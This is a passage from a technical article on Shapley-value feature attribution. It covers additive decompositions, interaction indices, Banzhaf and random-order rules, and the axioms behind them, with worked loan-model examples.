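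The product $x_2 x_3$ in the model's original formula equals 20 at this input, but the interaction is only 12. The other 8 is in the constant and single-feature terms. With the baseline (0, 0, 0), the nonzero terms are 3, 4 and 20, and the whole product counts as interaction. The size of an interaction therefore depends on the baseline, but its existence is a property of the model. Gevaert and Saeys prove that every function has a unique smallest collection of feature groups that any decomposition needs. Here, the collection consists of feature 1 alone and features 2 and 3 together.

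They also extend the construction from baselines to any removal operator, by applying inclusion and exclusion to the reduced models:

$$g_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, P_{N \setminus T}(f).$$

According to their Theorem 19, every family of removal operators produces an additive decomposition, and every additive decomposition comes from some family of removal operators. An additive decomposition is a set of functions, one for each group of features, that add up to the model and depend only on the features in their own group.

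Both directions have short proofs. If we start with removal operators, $g_S$ depends only on the features in $S$, because its formula uses only reduced models that depend on those features. The functions $g_S$ sum to the model with nothing removed, which is $f$.

If we start with a decomposition, we can define removing $T$ as deleting every function whose group contains a member of $T$. The remaining sum does not depend on $T$, and deleting nothing leaves $f$, so this is a valid removal operator. Inclusion-exclusion then recovers the original functions.

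The theorem doesn't guarantee that a decomposition is useful. For example, one could assign the whole model to the group of all features and zero to every other group. This corresponds to the uninformative removal operator from earlier, which returns 0 whenever any feature is missing. Every model then looks like one large interaction, and each feature's Shapley value is $f(x)/n$.

Even ordinary removal operators can give interactions that are hard to interpret. Gevaert and Saeys use the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ with correlated features that each average zero. If the average of $X_1X_2$ is $\sigma$, joint marginal removal gives the pair an interaction of $x_1x_2 + \sigma$. When $x_1 = 0$, the product is zero, but the pair still has an interaction of $\sigma$.

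Applying the same decomposition to this function again splits off new effects of $-\sigma$ for each feature, so the function wasn't a pure interaction. The product of marginals avoids this problem. For linear removal operators, Gevaert and Saeys prove that a second decomposition leaves the functions unchanged exactly when removing features one after another always gives the same result as removing them together.

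### Why the match fails for a loss

Gevaert and Saeys also write the pointwise game in terms of these functions:

$$v(S) = \Phi\Big(\sum_{T \subseteq S} g_T\Big)(x) - \Phi(g_\emptyset)(x).$$

The explained quantity $\Phi$ acts on the sum. If $\Phi$ only rescales the output, applying it to each function separately gives the same answer. A loss doesn't allow this. The table compares the dividends of the output game with those of the game on minus the squared error, for a correct answer of 20:

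| Coalition | Dividend, output | Dividend, minus squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 |
| 2 | 6 | 168 |
| 3 | 4 | 120 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | −24 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | −16 |
| 2 and 3 | 12 | −24 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | −48 |
| Total | 24 | 240 |

Feature 1 has no interactions in the model, but it interacts with every other feature in the loss game. The model outputs 3 with no features, which is 17 too low, and each added feature closes part of the gap. The loss squares the remaining gap, which multiplies the features' effects together. For features 1 and 2, the cross term is −2 · 2 · 6 = −24. The interaction is negative because feature 1 improves the prediction less once feature 2 has raised it.

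Applying the loss to feature 1's function alone wouldn't give the feature's dividend either. That would score the function's value, 2, as if it were the full prediction for a target of 20, giving −324 instead of 64.

The dividends of the loss game still add up to the total, and the Shapley value still splits each one equally among its features, but they describe the loss rather than the model's output. With a single baseline, one can restore the match between dividends and decomposition terms by decomposing the loss as a function of the features. This fails when removal averages over data, because the pointwise game averages the outputs before computing the loss.

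Variance is also non-linear, but if the features are independent and removal averages over them, the functions in the decomposition are uncorrelated and their variances add up. Each dividend in the variance game is then the variance of one function. Statisticians already used these variances, called Sobol' indices once rescaled, to measure which inputs drive a model. Gevaert and Saeys credit Owen (2014) with connecting them to Shapley effects.

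### Recovering the functions from feature scores

If a model has no interactions and removing a feature means setting it to a baseline value, each feature's Shapley value equals the value of its own function. Plotting the Shapley value against the feature's value over many inputs traces that function. Adding the functions for all the features to the constant recovers the model.

Interactions show up as vertical spread in such a plot. In the running example, the Shapley value of feature 2 is

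$$\varphi_2 = 2(x_2 - 1) + \tfrac12 (x_2 - 1)(x_3 - 1).$$

At $x_2 = 4$, the score is 12 if $x_3 = 5$ but 6 if $x_3 = 1$. An additive model would give the same score both times. (With conditional removal, correlation can also cause spread, so it is weaker evidence of an interaction in the model.)

Scores for one prediction can't reveal the interaction. The model $3 + (x_1 - 1) + 4(x_2 - 1) + 2.5(x_3 - 1)$ has no interactions, but it also gives scores of 2, 12 and 10 at (3, 4, 5).

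Gevaert and Saeys describe three earlier studies of this connection. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) showed that additive decompositions and explanations based on Shapley values correspond one to one, and proposed "n-Shapley values", which also score groups of features. Hiabu and colleagues (2023) linked SHAP to partial dependence plots, which show how the average output changes with a feature. This link can help people debug and edit models. Herren and Hahn (2022) computed SHAP values from a decomposition and used statistical tests for interactions to choose which coalitions to sample.

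The loss of information can matter a lot for text. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods that score words individually give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". Suppose, to make up some numbers, that each word alone lowers the sentiment score by 1 and the pair has a dividend of 4. Each word gets half the dividend, so its score is −1 + 2 = 1. The scores add up correctly, but a reader would wrongly conclude that "fails" on its own raises the sentiment score.

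### Scoring groups of features

Interaction indices give scores to groups as well as to single features. A dividend can serve as one, but it measures an interaction only when all the other features are absent. The Shapley interaction index averages over which of them are present. Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, trace it to work by Murofushi and Soneda in 1993 and by Grabisch in 1997, and define it as

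$$I(S) = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{(n-|A|-|S|)!\,|A|!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\; \Delta_S v(A),$$

where

$$\Delta_S v(A) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(A \cup L)$$

is the interaction among the members of $S$ when the features in $A$ are also present. For a single feature, this is the marginal contribution, and the index is the Shapley value. In terms of dividends, the index is

$$I(S) = \sum_{R \supseteq S} \frac{d(R)}{|R|-|S|+1}.$$

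The preprint by Gevaert and Saeys uses the same name as Pelegrina and colleagues for a different formula. For a pair among three players, Pelegrina and colleagues give the interaction without the third player and the interaction with it a weight of 1/2 each. The preprint gives them weights of 1/3 and 2/3, respectively.

One of the axioms that the preprint lists for the index shows which formula is right. If a group's members have no effect unless all of them are present, the axiom requires the group's interaction to equal the Shapley value it would get as a single player. In a game where three players produce 1 together and nothing otherwise, merging two of them leaves two players with a Shapley value of 1/2 each, so the pair's interaction must be 1/2. Pelegrina and colleagues' formula gives 1/2 and the preprint's gives 2/3, so the preprint's formula must belong to another index.

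The Shapley interaction index has a property that is easy to miss. The scores for single features already add up to the whole worth, so the scores for larger groups are extra information and not further shares of the total. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Gevaert and Saeys credit to Sundararajan and colleagues (2020), does divide the total among features and groups. The user chooses a maximum group size $k$. Groups smaller than $k$ get their dividends, and groups of size $k$ get

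$$\sum_{R \supseteq S} \frac{d(R)}{\binom{|R|}{k}}.$$

A group of size $k$ keeps its own dividend, and the groups of size $k$ inside any larger group share the larger group's dividend equally. When $k = 1$, this division gives the Shapley value.

All these indices agree on the pairs in the output game of the running example, which has no three-way interaction. The loss game does have one, and they differ:

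| Group | Dividend | Shapley interaction index | Shapley–Taylor, $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 28 | 64 |
| 2 | 168 | 128 | 168 |
| 3 | 120 | 84 | 120 |
| 1 and 2 | −24 | −48 | −40 |
| 1 and 3 | −16 | −40 | −32 |
| 2 and 3 | −24 | −48 | −40 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −48 | −48 | none |
| Sum of all scores | 240 | 56 | 240 |

For features 1 and 2, the Shapley interaction index adds half of the three-way dividend to the pair's own dividend, while Shapley–Taylor adds a third. Both are legitimate, because the usual axioms pick out one rule for single features but, as Gevaert and Saeys note, their extensions to groups don't. They also note that critics regard one of the extra axioms proposed for groups as designed merely to force uniqueness. Anyone who reports an interaction score should therefore name the index used.

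### When only small groups interact

A game with 20 features has more than a million dividends, but only 1,350 of them belong to groups of three or fewer features. If the larger groups contribute little, a much smaller calculation can approximate the game. Gevaert and Saeys used this idea in their earlier method PDD-SHAP, which approximates the low-order functions of a model once and then computes the scores for each prediction from them.

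Pelegrina and colleagues fit a simpler game to a sample of coalitions. This game is $k$-additive, meaning that no group of more than $k$ features interacts, and its Shapley values estimate those of the original game. With 14 features and $k = 3$, the simpler game has 469 interaction scores to fit, whereas the full game has 16,384 coalitions.

Pelegrina and colleagues prove that for $k$ up to 3, fitting the surrogate to all coalitions with suitable weights gives the exact Shapley values of any game, even one with interactions among more than $k$ features. They have no such guarantee for fitting it to a sample of coalitions, which is the only case where the method saves work.

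They tested it on datasets with 9 to 14 features, few enough to compute the exact values for comparison. Surrogates with $k$ of 1 or 2 converged slowly, which they take as a sign that pairwise interactions weren't enough to describe the games. Setting $k$ to 3 worked best overall. With enough samples, it beat KernelSHAP on four datasets, including the two used to explain single predictions, but KernelSHAP did better on the other two until the sample grew large.

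Explaining language models requires methods that can handle far longer inputs. Kang and colleagues say that earlier interaction methods handled about 20 features, while SPEX handles about 1,000. SPEX masks some of the words, sentences or image patches and records the model's output. It uses an error-correcting code to choose which parts to mask, which lets it identify the important interactions without checking every possible group. In their tests, SPEX reconstructed the outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score features individually.

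SPEX doesn't estimate dividends. An earlier algorithm did, but Kang and colleagues report that it failed in practice because it amplified noise. The formula for dividends explains why: a dividend for five features adds and subtracts 32 worths, so independent errors of equal size make its error about 5.7 times as large. SPEX uses Fourier coefficients, which average over all coalitions:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, u(S).$$

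These coefficients are also called interactions, but their values differ from the dividends. In the running example, the coefficient for features 2 and 3 is 3, a quarter of their dividend. The coefficient for the empty set is 12, the average of all the unshifted worths, rather than the constant 3. The constant shift lowers this coefficient to 9 and leaves the others unchanged.

SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs to explain an input with 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It runs the language model on randomly masked inputs, trains a set of decision trees to predict the model's outputs, and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the trees' accuracy on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task.

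The method relies on interactions being hierarchical, meaning that an important group usually contains important smaller groups. On the same two tasks, when a group had one of the largest coefficients, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one feature did too. The use of Fourier coefficients may account for some of this. A game with a single nonzero dividend, for a group of five features, has Fourier coefficients of equal size for all 32 subsets of that group. It would look perfectly hierarchical on this measure, although the dividends for all smaller groups are zero.

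Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on four datasets with 60 to 512 features per input, using models that included two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama. ProxySPEX predicted the models' outputs for new random masks about 15% to 25% better than a lasso that scored each feature separately. As the number of masks grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after the lasso had stopped, as one would expect if the lasso was missing interactions.

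However, this test mostly checks coalitions of about half the features, because it uses random masks. For a review of 256 words, nearly all the masks keep between 104 and 152 words. Butler and colleagues point out that one can calculate Shapley values directly from the fitted coefficients. But the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, and about four-fifths of the weight falls on sizes that the test almost never checks, so good predictions on the test don't guarantee accurate Shapley values.

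A game can also be manageable when it has many interactions. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) studies product games, where each feature has a factor $u_j$ and a coalition's worth is the product of its members' factors. The empty coalition is worth 1 before the shift. The dividend of any non-empty group is the product of $(u_j - 1)$ over its members, so every group interacts unless one of its factors is exactly 1.

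Splitting each of these dividends equally still leads to a short formula. Since $1/|R|$ is the integral of $t^{|R|-1}$ from 0 to 1, the sum over groups becomes

$$\varphi_i = (u_i - 1) \int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i} \big(1 - t + t\,u_j\big)\, dt.$$

With factors of 3 and 5, for example, the dividends are 2, 4 and 8, and the Shapley values are 6 and 8. The integrand is a polynomial, so evaluating it at about $n/2$ well-chosen points gives the exact integral. Mohammadi and colleagues explained predictions of a survival model with 396,065 features in about five minutes each on a graphics processor, or in 0.36 seconds with an error of up to one millionth per feature. The method also covers decision trees and other models that are sums of products, but not language models, whose outputs don't factor this way.

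## From the game to scores for features

A game with 20 features has more than a million worths, and a scoring rule reduces them to 20 scores, one per feature. This discards much of the information in the game, and each rule discards a different part. In the running example, where $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_2x_3$ at (3, 4, 5) with the baseline (1, 1, 1), a scoring rule reduces seven worths to three scores.

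### Removing one feature or adding one

The rules that take the least computation need the model's output for only $n + 1$ coalitions. Single removal scores a feature by how much the worth falls when we remove only that feature from the full input, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. Single addition scores it by the worth of the coalition that contains only that feature, $v(\{i\})$. Occlusion and LOCO use single removal, and so does permutation importance, which shuffles one column of the data and records the change in error. Gevaert and Saeys's example of single addition is the univariate predictors method, which trains a separate model on each feature.

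| Rule | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 2 | 18 | 16 | 36 |
| Single addition | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 12 | 10 | 24 |

The full coalition is worth 24. The three rules give feature 1 the same score and differ only in how they treat the 12 that features 2 and 3 produce together. Single removal counts the 12 twice, because removing either feature destroys all of it. Single addition leaves it out, because adding just one of them to the empty input produces none of it. The Shapley value counts it once, giving 6 each to features 2 and 3.

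With redundant features, the errors are reversed. Take $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, another of Gevaert and Saeys' examples, at the input (1, 2) with the baseline (0, 0). Feature 1 is worth 1 alone, feature 2 is worth 2 alone, and the pair is also worth 2. Single removal gives 0 and 1, which add up to less than the pair's worth, and single addition gives 1 and 2, which add up to more. The Shapley values are 0.5 and 1.5.

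Rescaling the scores to the right total doesn't solve the problem. In the running example, multiplying the single-removal scores by 24/36 gives about 1.3, 12 and 10.7. Feature 1 adds 2 to every coalition it joins, but its rescaled score is only 1.3 because the other two features interact.

Both rules are still useful. For example, a lender can use single removal to find how much a prediction would change if one record went missing. But the scores are misleading when read as shares of the prediction.

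### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value uses every coalition, like the Shapley value, but gives them all equal weight:

$$\beta_i(v) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right].$$

In the running example it gives 2, 12 and 10, the same as the Shapley value, because no interaction there involves more than two features. The two rules give different scores when three features interact.

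In the unanimity game with three features, all three together produce 1 and any smaller coalition produces 0. A feature's marginal contribution is 1 if both of the others are already present and 0 if not. Four coalitions exclude the feature, and only one of them contains both of the others, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4. When features enter one at a time, the feature contributes 1 only if it enters last, which happens in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The three Banzhaf values add up to only 3/4. With ten features, each Banzhaf value would be 1/512, and about 98% of the worth would be left unassigned.

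Banzhaf values need not add up to 1, which makes more sense in the study of voting, where they measure power. A voter's value is the chance that their vote decides the result when each of the others votes yes or no with equal probability. If there are three voters and a motion needs all their votes, each voter's chance is 1/4, and the three chances add up to 3/4.

If two players merge into one, the Banzhaf value also gives the new player the sum of their scores, which the Shapley value does not always do. Gevaert and Saeys call this property 2-efficiency. It matters for models because the division of data into columns is often arbitrary.

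Suppose income and repayment history are worth 1 together and nothing apart. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both give each feature 1/2. Now a programmer splits income into salary and bonus, and the three columns are worth 1 together but nothing if any is missing. The Shapley value gives each column 1/3, so income's total rises to 2/3 although the applicant and the prediction are the same. The Banzhaf value gives each column 1/4, so income's total stays at 1/2 but history's score falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

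The Shapley and Banzhaf values are both semivalues, which are weighted averages of marginal contributions whose weights depend only on the coalition's size. Gevaert and Saeys report that the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue with 2-efficiency and the Shapley value is the only one with ordinary efficiency, so no semivalue has both.

### Weighting the orders unequally

The Shapley value averages over all orders of entry with equal weight. A random-order rule instead gives each order $\pi$ a probability $p(\pi)$ of the user's choosing:

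$$\varphi_i^p(v) = \sum_{\pi} p(\pi) \left[ v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi) \right].$$

A random-order rule's scores always add up to $v(N)$, because the marginal contributions in each order add up to that amount. In 1988, Weber proved a converse for rules that score each feature by a weighted average of its marginal contributions, using nonnegative weights that are fixed in advance and add up to 1. If the scores from such a rule always add up to $v(N)$, it must be a random-order rule.

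In the running example, the probabilities affect only the scores of features 2 and 3, because whichever of the two enters later receives the 12. If feature 2 enters later with probability $q$, the scores of the three features are 2, $6 + 12q$ and $16 - 12q$. With equal weights, $q = 1/2$ and the scores are 2, 12 and 10.

Unequal weights can reflect causal order, as in asymmetric Shapley values, which let causes enter before their effects. They can also reflect the order in which information arrives. A lender might read an application form first and then pay for a credit report. In the two-feature loan example from the start, income was worth 10 alone, history 20, and the pair 50. If income always enters first, it scores 10 and history scores 40. The 40 is what the credit report added to what the lender already knew, so it is the relevant figure for deciding whether the report was worth buying.

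A third reason is that some features belong together. The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a value that averages only over orders in which the members of a group enter consecutively. In the split-income example, with salary and bonus as a group, four orders remain. History enters last in two of them, and salary and bonus in one each, so history scores 1/2 and salary and bonus score 1/4 each. The scores add up to 1, and history and income as a whole each have the same score as before the split. Grouping avoids the problem that splitting caused for both the Shapley and Banzhaf values.

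Someone has to choose the groups, though. In *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?*, Patil and Främling (2023) suggest that an insurance expert could group the inputs of a claims model into customer profile, customer history and vehicle profile. They concede that there is no firm criterion for choosing groups, and different users may want different groups for the same prediction.

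Weighting all orders equally is also a choice. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that the uniform distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution over orders, so it builds in the least information about which order is right. That is a sensible default for somebody who knows nothing about the features, but a lender usually knows something about them.

### What the uniqueness theorem fixes

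People often defend Shapley values as the only fair way to score features, based on the theorem that only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and linearity together. All four axioms are necessary, because other rules satisfy any three of them. The table shows one such rule for each dropped axiom, applied to the running example with a fourth feature that the model ignores.

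| Axiom dropped | A rule that satisfies the other three | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Banzhaf value | 2, 12, 10, 0 |
| Symmetry | Marginal contributions in the fixed order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 6, 16, 0 |
| Null player | Equal shares for all features | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| Linearity | Equal shares for all features except null players | 8, 8, 8, 0 |

(The Banzhaf value's scores do add up to 24 in this game, but they don't in every game, as efficiency requires.)

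The last row shows how much depends on linearity. In this game, no two features are interchangeable, and only the fourth is a null player. The first three axioms therefore require only that the fourth feature score 0 and the others add up to 24, so they would allow 24, 0, 0, 0. Linearity determines the individual scores because the game can be broken into unanimity games, and the scores from those must add up to the scores for the full game. The justification for giving feature 2 exactly 12 therefore depends on how the rule would treat other games, which may have nothing to do with the applicant's case.

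Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value can be derived without assuming linearity, because it is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and *strong monotonicity*. Strong monotonicity requires that if a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, its score must be at least as large too. This condition is easier to motivate than linearity. For example, if a lender updates a model so that income adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, income's score for the same applicant shouldn't fall.

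Lundberg and Lee relied on Young's theorem when they introduced SHAP. Their three conditions were local accuracy (efficiency with a base value), missingness (missing features get a score of zero), and consistency (their version of strong monotonicity). They left out symmetry because they believed that consistency implied it.

van Batenburg shows that it doesn't. His counterexample is a rule that uses a single fixed order. Take two features that output 1 if either is present alone, 3 if both are present and 0 if neither is. The features are interchangeable, but the rule gives 1 to the one that enters first and 2 to the one that enters second. It still meets all three of Lundberg and Lee's conditions. In fact every random-order rule does, if missing features are left out of the orders and given 0, so the three conditions can't single out the Shapley value.

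Adding symmetry back can contradict the other conditions, because Lundberg and Lee's setup allows features to be missing from the input. Suppose feature 1 is present, feature 2 is missing, and the two would contribute equally in any coalition. Missingness gives feature 2 a score of 0, so symmetry gives feature 1 a score of 0 too. If feature 1 raised the output by 1, no score accounts for that increase, and local accuracy fails. Van Batenburg's corrected theorem applies symmetry and consistency only to the features that are present, and the Shapley value is then the only rule that meets all four conditions.

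Even the corrected theorem takes the game as given. Changing the baseline in the running example changes the Shapley values, but both the old and new scores satisfy every axiom. Gevaert and Saeys note that changing the removal operator or the explained quantity doesn't affect which of the game's axioms a method satisfies. Once every coalition has a worth, a lender can use the theorem to decide how to divide 24 points, but not to check whether 24 was the right amount to divide.

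### Axioms about the game and axioms about the model

As we saw with conditional removal, the null player axiom doesn't guarantee a score of zero for a feature the model ignores. The axioms' intuitive names make it easy to mistake them for guarantees about the model.

Symmetry has the same problem. Suppose a model adds the incomes of two joint borrowers, $f = x_1 + x_2$, so swapping the incomes never changes the output. Both borrowers earn 50, and the baseline is 40 for the first and 20 for the second. The first borrower's income scores 10 and the second's scores 30. In general, when both features have the value $x$ and the baselines are $b_1$ and $b_2$, the Shapley values are

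$$\varphi_1 = x - b_1, \qquad \varphi_2 = x - b_2.$$

The two incomes get different scores even though the model treats them alike. This doesn't violate the symmetry axiom, because the first income alone is worth 10 and the second alone is worth 30, so they aren't interchangeable players in this game.

Gevaert and Saeys therefore state a second set of axioms, called functional axioms, directly about the model. The functional null axiom gives a score of zero to any feature that never affects the model's output. The functional symmetry axiom gives equal scores to two features if swapping them never changes the output and they have the same value at the input. Gevaert and Saeys also give conditions under which the game's axioms carry over to the model.

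For the null axiom, removing an ignored feature $i$ along with any other features $T$ must have no further effect:

$$P_{T \cup \{i\}}(f) = P_T(f).$$

Adding feature $i$ to a coalition then never changes the coalition's worth, so the feature is a null player, and any rule that satisfies the null axiom gives it zero. Baselines and both kinds of marginal removal meet the condition, but conditional removal doesn't, and retraining may not. For example, a lasso might give one of two correlated columns zero weight when trained on both, but use that column when retrained without the other.

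Their proposition needs one more premise to hold, that the constant cancels in the scores. They test the scoring rule on the shifted worths, which exclude the constant, but the method itself may use the unshifted ones. A rule that scores each feature by the model's output with only that feature present passes this test, yet it gives the whole constant to features the model ignores.

For symmetry, take two features $i$ and $j$ that the model treats alike and that have the same value at $x$. It must make no difference which of them is removed along with any other features $T$:

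$$P_{T \cup \{i\}}(f)(x) = P_{T \cup \{j\}}(f)(x).$$

The two features are then interchangeable players, so they get equal scores under the game's symmetry axiom, again provided the constant cancels. Gevaert and Saeys prove this for methods that explain the model's output. A single baseline meets the condition if it has the same value for every feature.

Gevaert and Saeys say that when substitutes come from data, marginal removal treats all features alike exactly when they all have the same distribution. This is right for the product of marginals, but identical distributions aren't enough for the joint marginal, because it preserves correlations among the removed features. An example is $f = x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with three standard normal features, where the first two have a correlation of 0.5 and the third is independent of both. When only feature 3 is present, the average output is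 0.5, because $X_1X_2$ averages 0.5. When only feature 1 or only feature 2 is present, the average output is 0. The Shapley values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, although the three features have the same value, the same distribution and the same role in the model.

Linearity carries over to feature scores only if removal and the explained quantity are both linear. In that case, if a model is the average of two others, its scores are the average of theirs. Scoring each tree in a random forest and averaging the scores therefore works for the forest's average output, but not for the log-odds of that average.

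Gevaert and Saeys use the functional axioms to describe how a method behaves and don't require every good method to satisfy them. The borrower example shows why this is sensible. A score of 30 is reasonable as a measure of how far the second borrower's income exceeds what second borrowers usually earn, but it would mislead applicants who wanted to know whether the lender treats their two incomes equally.

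### Should the scores have to add up?

Efficiency is the axiom with the most obvious appeal, because it lets a reader check the scores against the prediction. But with only one score per feature, it also requires the credit for an interaction to go to individual features, even though none of them produced it alone. Reporting 2, 6 and 4 for the features and 12 for the pair would describe the running example better than 2, 12 and 10, but it takes four numbers. Splitting a column can also shift credit between features, as it did with income, because more features then share the same total.

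For some tasks, the scores don't have to add up to a total. Finding the five most influential features, for example, only requires a ranking. Two methods from 2022, BANZHAF and WeightedSHAP, explain individual predictions with rules other than the Shapley value.

Il Idrissi and colleagues instead defend efficiency as the one essential axiom. It ties the scores to the quantity under study, and they argue that SHAP's main appeal is that it decomposes a prediction, whatever rule divides it. This is a good reason to want efficiency from anything that claims to be a decomposition, but it gives us little reason to trust the individual scores, since equal shares of 8, 8 and 8 are also efficient.

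Objections to linearity concern how it divides interactions. In the loan example, the Shapley value splits the surplus of 20 equally between income and history. One could argue that history should get more because it is worth twice as much alone. Linearity rules this out by treating the surplus as a separate game in which the two features are identical, regardless of what each is worth alone.

With two players, a proportional rule divides the whole worth in the ratio of what each is worth alone, so income gets 16.7 of the 50 and history gets 33.3. Suppose history's worth alone rises to 40 and the pair's worth rises to 70. Income still adds 10 if it enters first and 30 if it enters second, so its Shapley value stays at 20, but its proportional score falls to 14.

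By Young's theorem, a rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry, even if it isn't required to be linear, must either be the Shapley value or violate strong monotonicity. Giving up linearity also has practical drawbacks, because linearity allows programs to average scores over trees or baselines.

Proportional rules are also limited in explaining single predictions because a feature's worth can be negative. If one feature is worth −20 alone and the other 20, the rule divides by zero. If they are worth −10 and 20 alone and 50 together, the scores are −50 and 100. These rules are better suited to quantities such as variance, which can't be negative.

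### The 2025 case for other allocations

*Beyond Shapley Values*, the 2025 review by Il Idrissi and colleagues, makes the broadest case for considering alternatives to the Shapley value. They argue that its axioms were designed for dividing earnings among people and do little to justify using it to explain models. They recommend choosing a rule from one of two large families to suit the question.

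The first family, the Weber set, consists of the random-order rules. The second, the Harsanyi set, consists of the rules that divide each coalition's dividend among its members. The user chooses each member's share for each coalition. The shares can't be negative and must add up to 1. The Shapley value splits every dividend equally.

Every random-order rule belongs to the Harsanyi set. In any single order, each coalition's dividend goes to the member that enters last, because that member completes the coalition. A random-order rule therefore gives each member a share of the dividend equal to its probability of entering last among the coalition's members. The Harsanyi set also allows shares that no orders can produce. For example, a user could give the dividend of features 1 and 2 to feature 1, that of features 2 and 3 to feature 2, and that of features 3 and 1 to feature 3. No order can produce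 these shares, because feature 1 would have to enter after feature 2, feature 2 after feature 3, and feature 3 after feature 1.

Il Idrissi and colleagues single out efficiency, but every rule in both families also gives null players a score of zero, because every coalition that contains a null player has a dividend of zero. The rule that gives all features equal shares is efficient but belongs to neither family.

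Their main example is proportional marginal effects, a method that Herin and colleagues introduced in 2024 for dividing the variance of a model's output. Take $f = x_1 + x_2$ with three standard normal features. The model does not use feature 3. Features 1 and 3 have correlation $\rho$, and feature 2 is independent of both. A coalition's worth is the share of the output's variance that its features explain.

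| Rule | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{\rho^2}{4}$ | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac{\rho^2}{4}$ |
| Proportional marginal effects | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12$ | 0 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the Shapley values are 0.34, 0.5 and 0.16, so feature 3, which the model ignores, gets almost half as much credit as feature 1. Herin and colleagues' method applies a proportional rule to the value lost when each coalition is removed. Removing feature 3 while features 1 and 2 are present loses no value, so its share is zero.

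A careful choice of scoring rule can make up for at least some problems with the game. Both rows in this example use the same worths, which give feature 3 credit for its correlation with feature 1, but the second rule removes that credit. This seems to conflict with the review's claim that no scoring rule can correct a badly chosen worth.

Il Idrissi and colleagues also suggest designing new rules by optimisation. For example, one could choose the distribution over orders that best meets some goal, or set the shares of dividends using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving quantities as efficiently as possible. They say nobody has yet tried the second idea. The results would be hard to compare because, as they acknowledge, there is no ground truth for how much credit a feature deserves. This also weakens their report that proportional marginal effects measured importance more accurately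 than Shapley values on real datasets with highly correlated features.

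## What the scores can and cannot show about the model

Although there may be no right answer to how much credit a feature deserves, questions about how a model behaves have right answers that anyone who can run it can check. For instance, they can check whether a higher income would have raised the applicant's score, or whether the lender would have made the same decision whatever the applicant's debts were. We can therefore test whether a pointwise game and its scores can be used to answer such questions.

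### Different models with the same game

With the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the models $x_1x_2$ and $\min(x_1, x_2)$ have the same game:

| Features present | Point where the model runs | $x_1x_2$ | $\min(x_1, x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The product and the minimum therefore have the same scores too, but they differ on other inputs. If both features double from 1 to 2, the product rises to 4 but the minimum only to 2. An applicant can't learn from the game what doubling both features would do.

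The game can be used to compute how the output changes when features switch between their actual and baseline values. In the running example, $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_2x_3$ at (3, 4, 5) with the baseline (1, 1, 1), resetting feature 2 to 1 lowers the output from 27 to 9. This drop of 18 is the difference between two worths. The Shapley value of feature 2 is only 12, so the scores do not always show effects that can be computed from the game.

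If removal averages over data, each worth combines the outputs at many points, and nobody can recover the single outputs from it.

### A positive score doesn't mean that more is better

A feature can have a positive score even when increasing it would lower the output. For example, the one-feature model $f(x) = 4x - x^2$ outputs 3 at $x = 3$ and 0 at the baseline $x = 0$, so the feature scores +3. But the slope at $x = 3$ is $4 - 2 \cdot 3 = -2$, and raising $x$ to 4 brings the output back to 0. If $x$ is the applicant's number of credit cards, the score correctly shows that three cards are better than none, but an applicant who took it as advice to open a fourth would lose all 3 points. Any efficient rule would give the same score, because efficiency alone determines the score when there is only one feature.

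Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give a similar example that compares the output with an average. Their model is $2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$ the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so $x$ receives a score of 2. Although this score is positive, any change to $x$ would lower the output, because it is already at its maximum.

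They also consider a model that multiplies independent features that each average zero. Any coalition that leaves out a feature is worth 0, so all $n$ features score $f(x)/n$, whatever their values. At the input (10, 0.1), for example, the output is 1 and each feature scores 1/2. But adding 0.1 to the first feature raises the output by 0.01, while adding 0.1 to the second raises it by 1, so features with equal scores can differ greatly in the effect of a small change.

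### When the scores are no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn examples like these into a theorem. It applies to every method with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline distribution, which can be a dataset or a single point.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. (This isn't the linearity axiom for games.)

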